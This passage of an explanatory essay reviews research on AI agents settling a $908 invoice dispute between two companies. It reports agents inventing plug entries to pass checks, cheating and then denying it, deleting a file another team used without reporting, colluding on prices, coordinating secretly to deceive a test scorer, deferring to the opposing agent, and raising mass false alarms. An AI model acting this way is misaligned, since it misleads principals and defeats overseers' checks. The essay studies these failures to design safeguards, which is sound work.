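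From these runs they compiled A²-Failures, a list of 20 ways such exchanges go wrong. Several would matter in an invoice dispute. For example, agents sometimes declared a document unavailable without asking the agent that had it. In one legal task, the lead agent's memo listed an expert's report as "not provided", but the lead had never contacted the agent that held it. Whether a lead agent asked depended largely on whether its instructions named the documents the other agents held. A buyer's agent told only to resolve an invoice might therefore report that no price amendment exists without asking the supplier's agent. The buyer could reduce that risk by telling its agent that the supplier may have a relevant email.

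Agents also filed conflicting records when the task required matching ones. In a simulated security incident, an analyst's agent correctly identified the compromised server, but the lead's agent insisted on a different one. The analyst's agent objected, then entered the wrong server in the form but kept the right one in its notes. The equivalent in the $908 case would be a comment about 940 units next to a quantity field containing 1,000. Payment software would probably read only the field. Agents that avoided such conflicts confirmed the terms with each other line by line before filing.

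A related failure is lost provenance, where nobody can trace a filed record back to the instruction that authorized it. An example is a credit note with no link to the person or rule that allowed it.

No agent in the study went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, which is the most important finding for this dispute. Some redid calculations, but that only shows that the numbers are consistent. One agent accepted news reports that its peers had quoted, and counted four outlets as agreeing without opening any of the reports. The reports were genuine, so this did no harm. The same shortcut would be costly in the $908 case, where the supplier's invoice and the carrier's receipt both record a full delivery, but the person who signed the receipt didn't count the goods.

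Agents sometimes challenged a claim. A shopper's agent needed eight tents, and the merchant's agent said that only two were left until the factory sent more. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public warehouse board listed a carton of the same tents for dispatch about two weeks before the shopper's deadline, and asked how many were in stock. The merchant had 40, but its agent refused to give the number. The shopper's agent gave up and bought nothing.

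Shekkizhar and colleagues class this as detecting a contradiction without acting on it. That seems a little harsh, because the agent asked the right question and could not force an answer. But it could have told its principal that the merchant was withholding the stock count, which would have been more useful than reporting that no tents were available.

Agents did check each other's work when the procedure required it. In one task, an agent had to approve another agent's AI model file before release. It compared the file's output with the expected output at a test point and found a large difference. For the next attempt, it chose new test points so that the other agent could not prepare for the old ones. The file eventually passed with an exact match.

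### The hold on $428

A simulated escrow dispute shows how one unchecked statement can decide a case. A buyer and a seller disagreed about a $428 order, and a platform's agent held the money. The researchers had assigned the seller's agent to cover up the problem.

The seller's agent told the platform that the parcel had arrived, gave a tracking number, and said the destination postcode matched the order. The buyer's agent gave a different tracking number. According to the carrier's data for that number, the parcel had gone to the wrong address and was on its way back. The buyer's agent asked for a refund.

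The platform's agent noticed that the tracking numbers differed, which ruled out paying the seller under the platform's policy. The policy allowed a refund if the postcode in the seller's record differed from the one on the order, which was 94110, in San Francisco. The agent accepted the seller's statement that the two matched, so it refused the refund and left the money on hold. But the seller's filed record gave the postcode as 10001, in New York. If the agent had used that postcode, it would have refunded the buyer's $428 under the policy.

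The agent made the error by applying the platform's policy to what the seller said about a record instead of to the record itself. The policy wasn't at fault, and the platform was neutral, with no stake in the money, but that didn't prevent the error. A precedence table has the same weakness. If the buyer's goods receipt governs quantity, the supplier's agent should get the receipt, with its date and the name of whoever counted, instead of a message summarizing it.

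### A $24,000 settlement with a leak

In another scenario, a client wanted credits from a software vendor whose service had failed. The two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet, filed matching records of a $24,000 settlement and a stronger uptime guarantee. They passed all ten outcome checks, which tested, for example, whether the credit was within the vendor's authority and whether the two amounts agreed.

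During the talks, however, the vendor's agent had justified not paying for one incident by blaming a delay on the client's own traffic, an explanation its principal wanted kept confidential. The outcome checks could not detect this disclosure because they covered only what the agents filed. The researchers found it in a separate review of the messages. A supplier's agent could make the same mistake in the $908 case by mentioning that its packing line had miscounted twice that month. The credit might still be fair, but the buyer could use the admission in later disputes.

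Matching records don't guarantee a good deal either. In the contract negotiations, the agents reached 175 valid agreements, but for 73 of them, a different deal would have left at least one side better off and neither worse off.

The study also included a simulated car market in which several buyers' agents dealt with one dealer. When the researchers prompted the buyers' agents to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. One refusal described the plan as bid rigging. None colluded without such a prompt. That is reassuring about agents with ordinary instructions, but the incentive to collude was a lower price, and the researchers did not test whether a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent would accept a false count just to close a dispute.

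Shekkizhar and colleagues used AI agents to tag events in the recordings, and people checked the tags that mattered most, so the study may have missed some failures. It may also have missed some successful checks, which could undermine the finding that no agent ever re-checked a fact. Anthropic's models ran only in Anthropic's own software, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of a model from that of the program around it. They describe which failures occur, not how often a company should expect them.

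### Tests on accounting work

An agent also has to read its own principal's files correctly before it can question anyone else's. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. In 61 of them, the model had to reconcile two sources and explain or correct the differences. Accountants wrote the tasks and a marking checklist for each, with about 14 points on average. Each model tried every task eight times.

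The four best models on reconciliation did as follows. The last three columns cover all 160 tasks.

| Model | Checklist points met on reconciliation | Fully correct on a single attempt | Fully correct at least once in eight | Fully correct all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.2% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
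| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.8% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |

These scores probably understate how well the models would do on routine work, because the researchers started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the sets on which three earlier models did worst. But they also removed 24 tasks like the $908 case, in which information was missing and the right response was to decline or ask a question.

The best models usually found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An agent that made the same mistake with the supplier's email would treat a proposed price as agreed.

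In a sample task that the researchers published, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees in the wrong account, so they were missing from both its ledger of costs advanced to clients and the matching account in the general books. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two records. Both showed zero, so the model concluded that no correction was necessary. It had not opened the document that explained how to treat those fees.

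With a limit of $50 per task, an attempt cost about $32 on average with Claude Fable 5 and about $5 with Muse Spark 1.1, and their scores were similar. Both amounts are small compared with $908, but on tasks this hard, an attempt with either model would produce a completely correct answer less than one time in ten.

Newer models may do better. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, which runs the test, lists several that the July paper did not cover, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Comparing them with the models in the table above would take some care, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a set of 100 tasks instead of 160.

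In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how models use evidence. They built 710 made-up cases from invoices, bank statements, contracts and irrelevant documents. In 480 of them, a model had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce a balance sheet. GPT-5, the best of the six models tested, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of these 480 cases.

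On a smaller set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were correct. Firmer instructions about citations barely helped. The model got everything right, including the citations, in only 5% of cases. Wrong citations matter more between two companies than within one, because a buyer's agent that reports the correct 940 units but cites the receipt for another delivery gives the supplier a good reason to reject the claim.

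The other 230 cases contained a deliberate contradiction, which the model was supposed to report instead of producing accounts. Overall, the six models noticed a problem in about 80% of attempts and identified its type in 72%. The rate ranged from 98% for a bank statement with the wrong closing balance to 23% for an unsupported claim to recover tax, and was 60% for an invoice whose own figures did not add up.

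Tumpati and colleagues also gave three models feedback when their balance sheets did not match their own entries. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the models became worse at reporting contradictions. Scores on contradictions fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last drop could be chance. The feedback seems to have led the models to make the figures agree when they should have reported that the documents conflicted. A company that judges its agent by how many discrepancies the agent clears might get the same result.

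Models can also report errors that aren't there. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) gave models the financial statements of 43 large American companies, some intact and some with one altered figure. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the intact statements as wrong. In seven of those nine, including the runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged every one. At a company that handles 50,000 invoices a year, 1% of them wrong, an agent that flagged 95% of the correct invoices would raise about 47,000 false alarms.

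The models' arithmetic was usually correct. Panda examined 41 false alarms from GPT-4.1 and found that 39 involved real differences with innocent explanations. The statements left out some minor items, so the listed items did not add up to the totals, and the model treated the gap as a mistake. A buyer's agent could make a similar error by reporting a shortage when the rest of an order is still on a second truck.

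One model, Claude Sonnet 4, caught all 62 altered statements and raised no false alarms, but some of the altered figures had stray decimals that revealed the changes. After Panda rounded the figures, the model caught 79%. Panda also warns that the results depend on the prompt, which listed relationships to check and may have encouraged models to find fault. Newer models have since replaced those used in this test and in FinBalance, so the types of error are more informative than the rates.

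In a small test, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, had a single agent compare nine invoices with a company's expense report. There was a $40 difference between the two, which the agent found in six of ten trials, and it was equally confident in all ten. The researchers asked it to verify its work in five trials where it had the right answer, and it switched to a wrong answer in three.

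Their employer, Isotopes AI, sells a system in which separate agents review each other's output, and that system found the $40 in 18 of 20 trials. With so few trials, a gap that large in the system's favor would arise by chance about one time in 13 if both approaches were equally good. Still, a separate reviewer plausibly helps more than asking the same agent whether it is sure. The reviewing agents worked from the same invoices and expense report, though, so they could catch a misread total but not a miscounted delivery.

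*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a newer test, compares models' entries with a real organization's ledger. This makes the work more realistic, but the test treats the ledger as correct, which is the very point in dispute when two organizations' records conflict. A model could score perfectly on such a test by reproducing the organization's mistakes.

### What a real check would take in the $908 case

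None of these studies had two companies' agents reconcile an invoice, so the evidence comes from related tasks. It suggests that agents can find and compare documents fairly well but shouldn't make the final decision about what the documents prove. In the $908 case, the agents would also need evidence that isn't in any document yet.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
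| Recount of the sealed cartons | How many units are in the warehouse | Warehouse staff, at the buyer's agent's request |
| Barcodes on the cartons | Which cartons are missing, if any | Each agent, from its own company's scans |
| Packing scans | How many units the supplier packed | Supplier's agent, if nobody has deleted them |
| Carrier's weights and tracking data | Whether all 50 cartons were on the truck | Either agent, if the carrier's system allows it; otherwise the carrier's staff |
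| Original price email and any reply | What the supplier proposed and whether anyone accepted | Each agent, from its own company's mailboxes |
| List of staff who can agree to prices | Whether a reply committed the buyer | Buyer's agent or purchasing manager |

The agents could do most of the checking on price. The buyer's agent should search its own company's mailboxes for the email instead of relying on a copy from the supplier's agent, which might be incomplete. If it found that a purchasing clerk had replied "fine", it would also have to check whether the clerk had authority to change a price. A person should confirm the clerk's authority, since Claude Fable 5 got a similar step wrong with the donor's money.

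Neither agent can count the cartons, but they could narrow the question if each carton had its own barcode. The supplier's agent would send the 50 codes it had recorded as shipped, the buyer's agent would send the 47 it had recorded as received, and comparing the lists would identify the three cartons in dispute. Asking the carrier about those three cartons is much more likely to produce an answer than asking whether the delivery was complete.

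The carrier's weight could help too, because three cartons out of 50 are about 6% of the load. But it is independent evidence only if the carrier put the truck on a scale rather than copying the weight from the supplier's paperwork. The agents would also need to check where the receipt's figure of 50 cartons came from. An agent that simply counted documents might side with the invoice and the receipt over the warehouse's count, because two documents agree.

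The recount should come first, while the cartons are still sealed. Only the buyer can arrange it, and the buyer may not want to, because it would owe another $708 at its own price if the recount found 1,000 units. A competent agent that served only the buyer's interest might wait for staff to unpack the cartons. The supplier therefore needs a right to demand the recount, as in the precedence table, and its agent needs an instruction to use that right before the deadline.

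Companies can also write the other checks into the procedure, since the agents in the A²-Failures study tested each other's work only when the procedure required it. For example, the software could reject any shortage claim that lacks a list of carton codes, and any price-change claim that lacks the original email and the reply.

Even a complete inquiry might not resolve the billing dispute. Suppose the recount found 940 units and the packing scans showed 1,000, because three cartons had disappeared from the truck. Both companies' records would then be right, and who pays for the missing 60 units would depend on how the contract defines quantity.

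## Could the two agents agree on a false record?

When two records differ, somebody has a reason to look for the cause. Once they match, the buyer usually pays and nobody looks further, even if both records are wrong. A false match can therefore cost a company more than an open dispute, because the company doesn't know it has lost anything. If the agents instead label their agreement a settlement, both counts stay on file and it is clear that the facts are unresolved.

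Two agents could agree on a false record in four ways. One agent might make a plug entry to get past a check, or give way to the other agent without any new evidence. Both might make the same mistake, or they might collude. The table assumes that 940 units arrived in the $908 case and that the agreed price was $11.80.

| Cause | Example | Who loses | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug entry | Buyer's agent raises the goods receipt to 1,000 units so that the three-way match succeeds | Buyer, by $708 | A changed receipt with no recount behind it, and 60 units missing at the next stock count |
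| Deference | Buyer's agent accepts $12.00 because the supplier's agent insists | Buyer, by $188 | A price that changed after a message, with no new document |
| Shared mistake | Both agents overlook a line in the email that limits the new price to later orders | Buyer, by $188 | None, until somebody rereads the email |
| Collusion | Both agents record 50 cartons packed when the supplier packed 47, so that the carrier pays for three | Carrier or its insurer | Packing scans or weights that contradict the record, and perhaps the agents' messages |

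The buyer loses in three rows only because the example assumes the buyer's figures were right. If 1,000 units had arrived and the supplier's agent had accepted the buyer's count, the supplier would have lost $708.

### Forcing the totals to match

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of whether language models could close a company's books each month. The test used a year of financial data from a real software company, with a human accountant's work as the baseline, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. The strongest models were more than 95% accurate in the first months, but their mistakes carried forward and accuracy later fell below 85%. When a balance didn't match the bank's, some models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference, which let the automated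 check pass.

Like any plug entry, this adds a second error to the books. It also removes the gap, which was the evidence that a transaction was missing or wrong.

The AccountingBench models are out of date, but newer tests don't show that the problem has gone away. No model scored above 85% in a test by the software vendor DualEntry, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a fault closer to a plug. A model may identify a discrepancy early in its work, then omit or contradict it in the final entry, so someone who reads only the entry wouldn't know the model had noticed a problem.

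The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

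At a company with 500 wrong invoices a year, those rates would mean about four plugs with GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 300 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough because the rates aren't specific to invoice matching. The rates also come from only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little. For example, the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

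Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A company would do better to prevent the agent that matches invoices from editing goods receipts, as companies already separate those duties among their staff. If only the warehouse can change the receipt, and only after a recount, the agent can still report a false match but can't change the receipt to support it.

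### Giving way to the other agent

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned role and starts to behave like the agent on the other side. In one conversation, a customer's agent booking a hotel room began to propose packages as though it worked for the hotel. The hotel's agent accepted a package without correcting the customer's agent.

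The Salesforce researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between customers' and sellers' agents. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model, and extra reasoning barely reduced them. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Supply-chain purchasing, the setting most similar to an invoice dispute, had the lowest rates for most models. GPT-4o echoed in 17% of those conversations, compared with 58% of those about car sales.

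About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. A company that checked only whether deals were completed would have missed every case. Echoing began at around the eighth turn on average, which is a good reason to keep exchanges between agents short. Making each agent state its role in a fixed field with every message cut the rate of echoing to 9% among the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested this way.

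These models are more than a year old, and the study measured whether agents lost their roles, not whether they accepted false claims. An agent could keep its role and still believe a wrong count. But a buyer's agent that began arguing for the supplier's count of 1,000 units would have stopped doing the job the buyer needed, even if that count were correct.

Agents can also copy cheating that they see accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but agents could report the fault. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

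Those figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An invoice system can create the same problem. If the software closes a case only when the receipt equals the invoice, an agent with a true count of 940 has no honest way to close it. If somebody closed an earlier case with a plug, a made-up figure that forces the records to match, the agent could learn from that case that doing so works.

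Marking the plug as rejected might not be enough. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. A company should therefore keep its old plugs in the log for auditors but remove them from the examples its agents consult.

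Starting a new session for each dispute should help too. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem, it cheated 70% of the time. A fresh agent given only its predecessor's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

Vaid's agents were all teammates working on programming problems. A buyer's agent has more reason to doubt a supplier's agent than a coder has to doubt a colleague, so 94% is probably far too high an estimate for an invoice dispute.

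Checks can also disappear because each agent leaves them to somebody else, a problem that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked agents to write a program that would choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was, on average, 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of a manager and eight coders than for those written by a single agent. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

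Agents in the teams were less likely to check the finished system for dangerous failures, and more likely to ignore a failure or treat it as somebody else's concern. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it.

Unlike these teams, two companies' agents don't share a goal, but they could divide responsibility just as badly. The supplier's agent might assume that the buyer's warehouse had counted the cartons, while the buyer's agent assumed that the supplier's packing scans were enough. The companies' procedure should specify who must establish the count, and that party should still have to do so even if the other side agrees with its record.

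### Making the same mistake

Suppose each agent independently gets 5% of invoices wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong value a tenth of the time. Both are then wrong on 0.25% of invoices, and they agree on a false value for 0.025%. At a company that handles 50,000 invoices a year, that is 12 or 13 invoices.

A fault could also lead both agents to the same wrong value in 2% of cases, for example if both companies use the same scanning software and it reads "18 per carton" as 20. False matches would then rise to about 1,000 a year, roughly 80 times as many as without the fault. Each agent's error rate would rise only from 5% to about 7%, so a company that tested its agent alone might not think the fault important.

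The assumption about coinciding values may be optimistic. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. An invoice has a similarly popular wrong answer because the supplier's figure is printed on it.

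Using models from different companies may not stop the two agents from making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong. On one set of questions, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

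Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from related errors. If each agent has a 5% error rate, a correlation of 0.36 raises the overlap from 0.25% to 1.96%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 1.49%.

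Those two correlations come from tests of 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, in which the researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's judgments from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families, but the rate of false agreement was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With a second type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher between families. A model from another family may make less similar mistakes but more of them, which can cancel the benefit of using a different family.

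So a buyer that wants fewer false matches should choose a model first for its accuracy and then for its difference from the supplier's. It should also give its agent different evidence, since two agents that read the same packing list can't discover a miscount in it.

### Colluding

The clearest evidence of collusion between language-model agents comes from experiments on pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

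The AI testing company Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, proposed common prices to its rivals, and they agreed. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. In the A²-Failures study, by contrast, no buyer's agent colluded unless the researchers prompted it to, so instructions and incentives seem to matter a great deal.

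These experiments apply only partly to reconciliation. Two sellers can both gain by raising their prices because their customers pay more, but whatever the buyer gains from the disputed $908, the supplier loses. The two agents would therefore have a reason to collude over the invoice only if an outsider paid, such as the carrier, an insurer or a tax authority, or if the agents' own targets differed from their principals' interests.

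The second possibility is more worrying because companies could create it by accident. If each company rewards its agent for closing cases, both agents gain from making the records match quickly, whichever company loses money as a result. An operator that earns more when cases close quickly would have the same incentive. The same two agents might also handle hundreds of invoices a year, and the pricing experiments relied on such repeated dealings.

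Agents have already worked together against a check. Faisal reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. These agents all worked for one company and shared a goal, so they had no conflicting interests. The two agents in an invoice dispute work for different organizations, but they could also come to share a goal if each only had to satisfy the same matching software.

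No experiment has yet tested whether a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent would knowingly record a false count to close a dispute. For now, deliberate collusion seems less likely than one agent deferring to the other or both making the same mistake, but it would be harder to prove.

### What auditors gain from asking the other side

Auditors have long relied on customers and suppliers keeping separate records. To check that a supplier's customers owe what its books show, an auditor can write to the customers and ask. The standards governing this practice are AS 2310, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, and ISA 505, its international counterpart.

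Both standards treat evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence from the company's own files. The auditor must control the process by choosing whom to ask, sending the request and receiving the reply directly, so that the company can't alter either. In the $908 case, if the supplier's auditor asked the buyer to confirm a debt of $12,000, the buyer would report $11,092, and the auditor would have to investigate the difference.

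A request that asks the customer to reply only if they disagree provides weaker evidence, since silence may mean nobody read it. Companies should treat an agent's failure to object the same way, even if a contract or a tax system counts it as acceptance.

Confirmation works because the customer has its own records and usually doesn't want to overstate its debts, but neither condition is certain. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged employees of several suppliers to US Foodservice, a food distributor, with signing false confirmations for its auditors. The letters overstated the promotional payments the suppliers had made or owed to the distributor. The two sides' records agreed even though their interests in the money were opposed, and the distributor's investors were among those misled.

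If a reply looks unreliable, ISA 505 requires auditors to get further evidence and consider whether the risk of fraud is higher than first thought. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, also requires them to consider possible collusion when they reassess earlier evidence. In practice, auditors need evidence that the suspected parties don't control. For the $908 invoice, this could be the carrier's own weights, the bank's record of the payment, or an unannounced count in the warehouse.

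If both agents use the same AI model, the buyer's confirmation is weaker evidence, even when nobody means to deceive. Suppose both agents misread the price email as $12.00. The supplier's auditor asks the buyer to confirm that price, and the buyer's agent checks the same email and wrongly confirms it. The reply comes promptly and directly from another company, but it adds almost nothing to the supplier's own record because both agents made the same mistake.

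A shared vendor could do more damage, because one software fault or one dishonest employee could change both companies' records. AS 2310 partly addresses this risk by requiring the auditor to assess whether an intermediary that transmits confirmations has controls to prevent anyone from intercepting or altering replies, and whether the audited company could override those controls. Auditors could ask the same about a vendor whose agents prepare the replies. They should also ask which model and source documents each company used, and send some requests to a person who will check the delivery or the contract directly.

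### Making false matches less likely

The agents can easily commit to their figures in advance. Each sends a hash of its count and price before either sees the other's. Both then reveal their figures, and software checks them against the hashes. Each agent must add a random string before hashing, or the other could hash every plausible quantity until one matched. This prevents an agent from copying the other's figure and presenting it as its own. If an agent later changes its figure, the software can require the document that justified the change.

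The timing is difficult, though, because the buyer usually sees the supplier's figures on the invoice before counting anything. The warehouse would have to lock its count before the buyer's agent opened the invoice. A commitment also doesn't fix a mistake that both agents have already made, and two colluding agents could commit to the same false number.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest finding some shared mistakes, without knowing the truth, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. The agents could judge "the new price applies to this order" and "the new price does not apply to this order" separately. If both agents accept both statements, each must have made a mistake. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the models' written answers and the test. The rest were consistent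 errors, where both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so no contradiction appeared.

Companies can also test their agents by planting errors. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) put detectable opportunities to cheat into computing tasks, so that software could identify each cheat without relying on a person or another model. Two companies could do the same with invoices by hiding a known shortage in some cases and checking whether their agents report it. If the agents let through one planted error in fifty, the companies would need to plant 149 errors for a 95% chance of seeing at least one get through.

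Planted errors belong in a test copy of the system, since a fake invoice in the real one could end up in a payment or a tax return. But agents might behave better if they recognized that they were being tested. Planted errors also cover only the mistakes somebody thought of, and probably nobody would have thought of the misread carton size.

Recounting a random sample of deliveries can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The sample has to include deliveries whose invoices matched, because ordinary checks examine only those that didn't. Recounts would expose a common fault quickly but would rarely catch isolated errors. Suppose a company with 50,000 deliveries a year recounted 1% of them, or 500. If the two records agreed on the wrong quantity for 2% of deliveries, the recounts would find about ten cases a year. If the rate were 0.025%, they would find about one every eight years.

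People who don't know the expected number can recount sealed cartons to find a false quantity, whatever its cause, but a recount can't verify the price. To check the price, someone outside the process should reread the original order and amendment for a sample of matched invoices.

Companies also need to change what they reward. In Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they weren't told how the system accepted work, and 30 of 68 cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Telling an invoice agent that "cases close when the records match" could have a similar effect. The agent should be able to finish the job by reporting that 940 and 1,000 don't match and that it can't tell which is right.

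If agents earned credit for every problem they reported, however, they might flood the staff with false alarms. A fairer measure would use the recounts and planted errors to check whether each agent's matches were true and its reports justified. Leaving a case unresolved would also have to count as a proper result, so somebody must be available to take over those cases.

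## When should a person take over?

If an agent may report that it can't tell which record is right, somebody has to decide which of those reports a person should review. Review costs money, and reviewers also make mistakes. A person should take over when the errors they are likely to correct outweigh both the cost of the review and the errors they are likely to add.

### A rule for escalation

Let p be the chance that the agents' answer is wrong and L the loss from a wrong answer. Without review, the expected loss is p·L. Suppose a reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability r but spoils a right one with probability f. A wrong answer then survives with probability p(1 − r), and a new one appears with probability (1 − p)f. If the review costs c, it is worth having when:

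(p·r − (1 − p)·f)·L > c

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2), and a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong answers (r = 0.7) but spoils 5% of right ones (f = 0.05). Review then corrects a wrong answer in 14% of cases and spoils a right one in 4%, so it raises the share of right answers by 10 percentage points. If a wrong answer loses L dollars, review saves a tenth of L on average, which exceeds its $40 cost (c) when L is above $400. The $908 case therefore goes to a person, because review saves an expected $90.80 before its cost.

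If the companies treat the missing cartons and the price difference separately, a review of the $708 in cartons is worth about $71, while a review of the $188 price difference is worth only about $19. But the emailed amendment may also affect later orders. If the buyer orders 1,000 units a month, a difference of 20 cents a unit adds up to $600 after three orders, and by then it is worth asking the purchasing manager.

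Delay can lower r because a recount is possible only while the cartons are sealed. If r fell to 0.3, reviewing the whole $908 would be worth about $18, which is less than the review costs.

Review can also do harm when the agents are usually right. It helps only if p is greater than f/(r + f), which is 6.7% with these numbers. John Landy of the payments company Billtrust warns in PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026) that a 1% error rate can mean 100 problems a day, which implies 10,000 daily transactions. If people reviewed all 10,000 with the same r and f, they would correct 70 wrong answers and spoil 495 right ones.

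A company therefore has to identify cases where the agents are more likely to be wrong, such as those where they still disagree after exchanging evidence. An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide, as the test with the $40 expense difference showed. Recounts and rereadings of past disputes would give a better estimate of p.

The formula counts a loss to either company. A buyer that counted only its own losses would leave an error in its favor uncorrected, so the two companies should agree in advance on the threshold and who pays for reviews.

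### Adding up small discrepancies

Suppose a supplier's software rounds prices up, making each invoice $20 too high. Reviewing one invoice is worth $2 but costs $40, so none of them reaches a person, and after 500 invoices the buyer has lost $10,000. Because the errors share a cause, one review can deal with all of them, and by the same formula that review is worth $1,000. The total overcharge passes the $400 threshold at the 21st invoice.

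The software should therefore keep totals by supplier, product, price clause and warehouse. The totals should include discrepancies within the tolerance, and a settlement shouldn't reset them. But adding discrepancies together makes sense only where a common cause is plausible. If the 500 differences were unrelated slips, someone would have to investigate each one, and $20 wouldn't justify the work.

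It also helps to record both the net and gross totals. Overcharges and undercharges of $20 may cancel out in the net total, but 500 of them would still suggest a problem with the process.

### Triggers that a money threshold misses

Some cases need a person whatever the disputed amount, usually because that amount is a poor measure of what could go wrong.

| Trigger | How it might arise in the $908 case | What the person should do first |
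|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | The carrier's receipt has the same number as one for an earlier delivery | Preserve the documents and tell someone outside purchasing |
| Changed bank details | The supplier's agent accepts $11,092 but asks for payment to a new account | Call the supplier on a number already on file |
| A contradiction the agents can't explain | The warehouse scanned 50 carton codes but counted 47 cartons | Go and look at the cartons |
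| An agent acting beyond its authority | The buyer's agent can't change the goods receipt, so it adds a $708 charge to make the totals match | Stop the agent and reverse the entry |
| A pattern that always favors one side | The buyer's count was the lower one in each of the last ten discrepancies | Arrange a joint count of the next delivery |

If the bank details have changed, the whole $11,092 is at risk, and perhaps every later payment. A dispute also gives a fraudster a plausible reason to write to the buyer.

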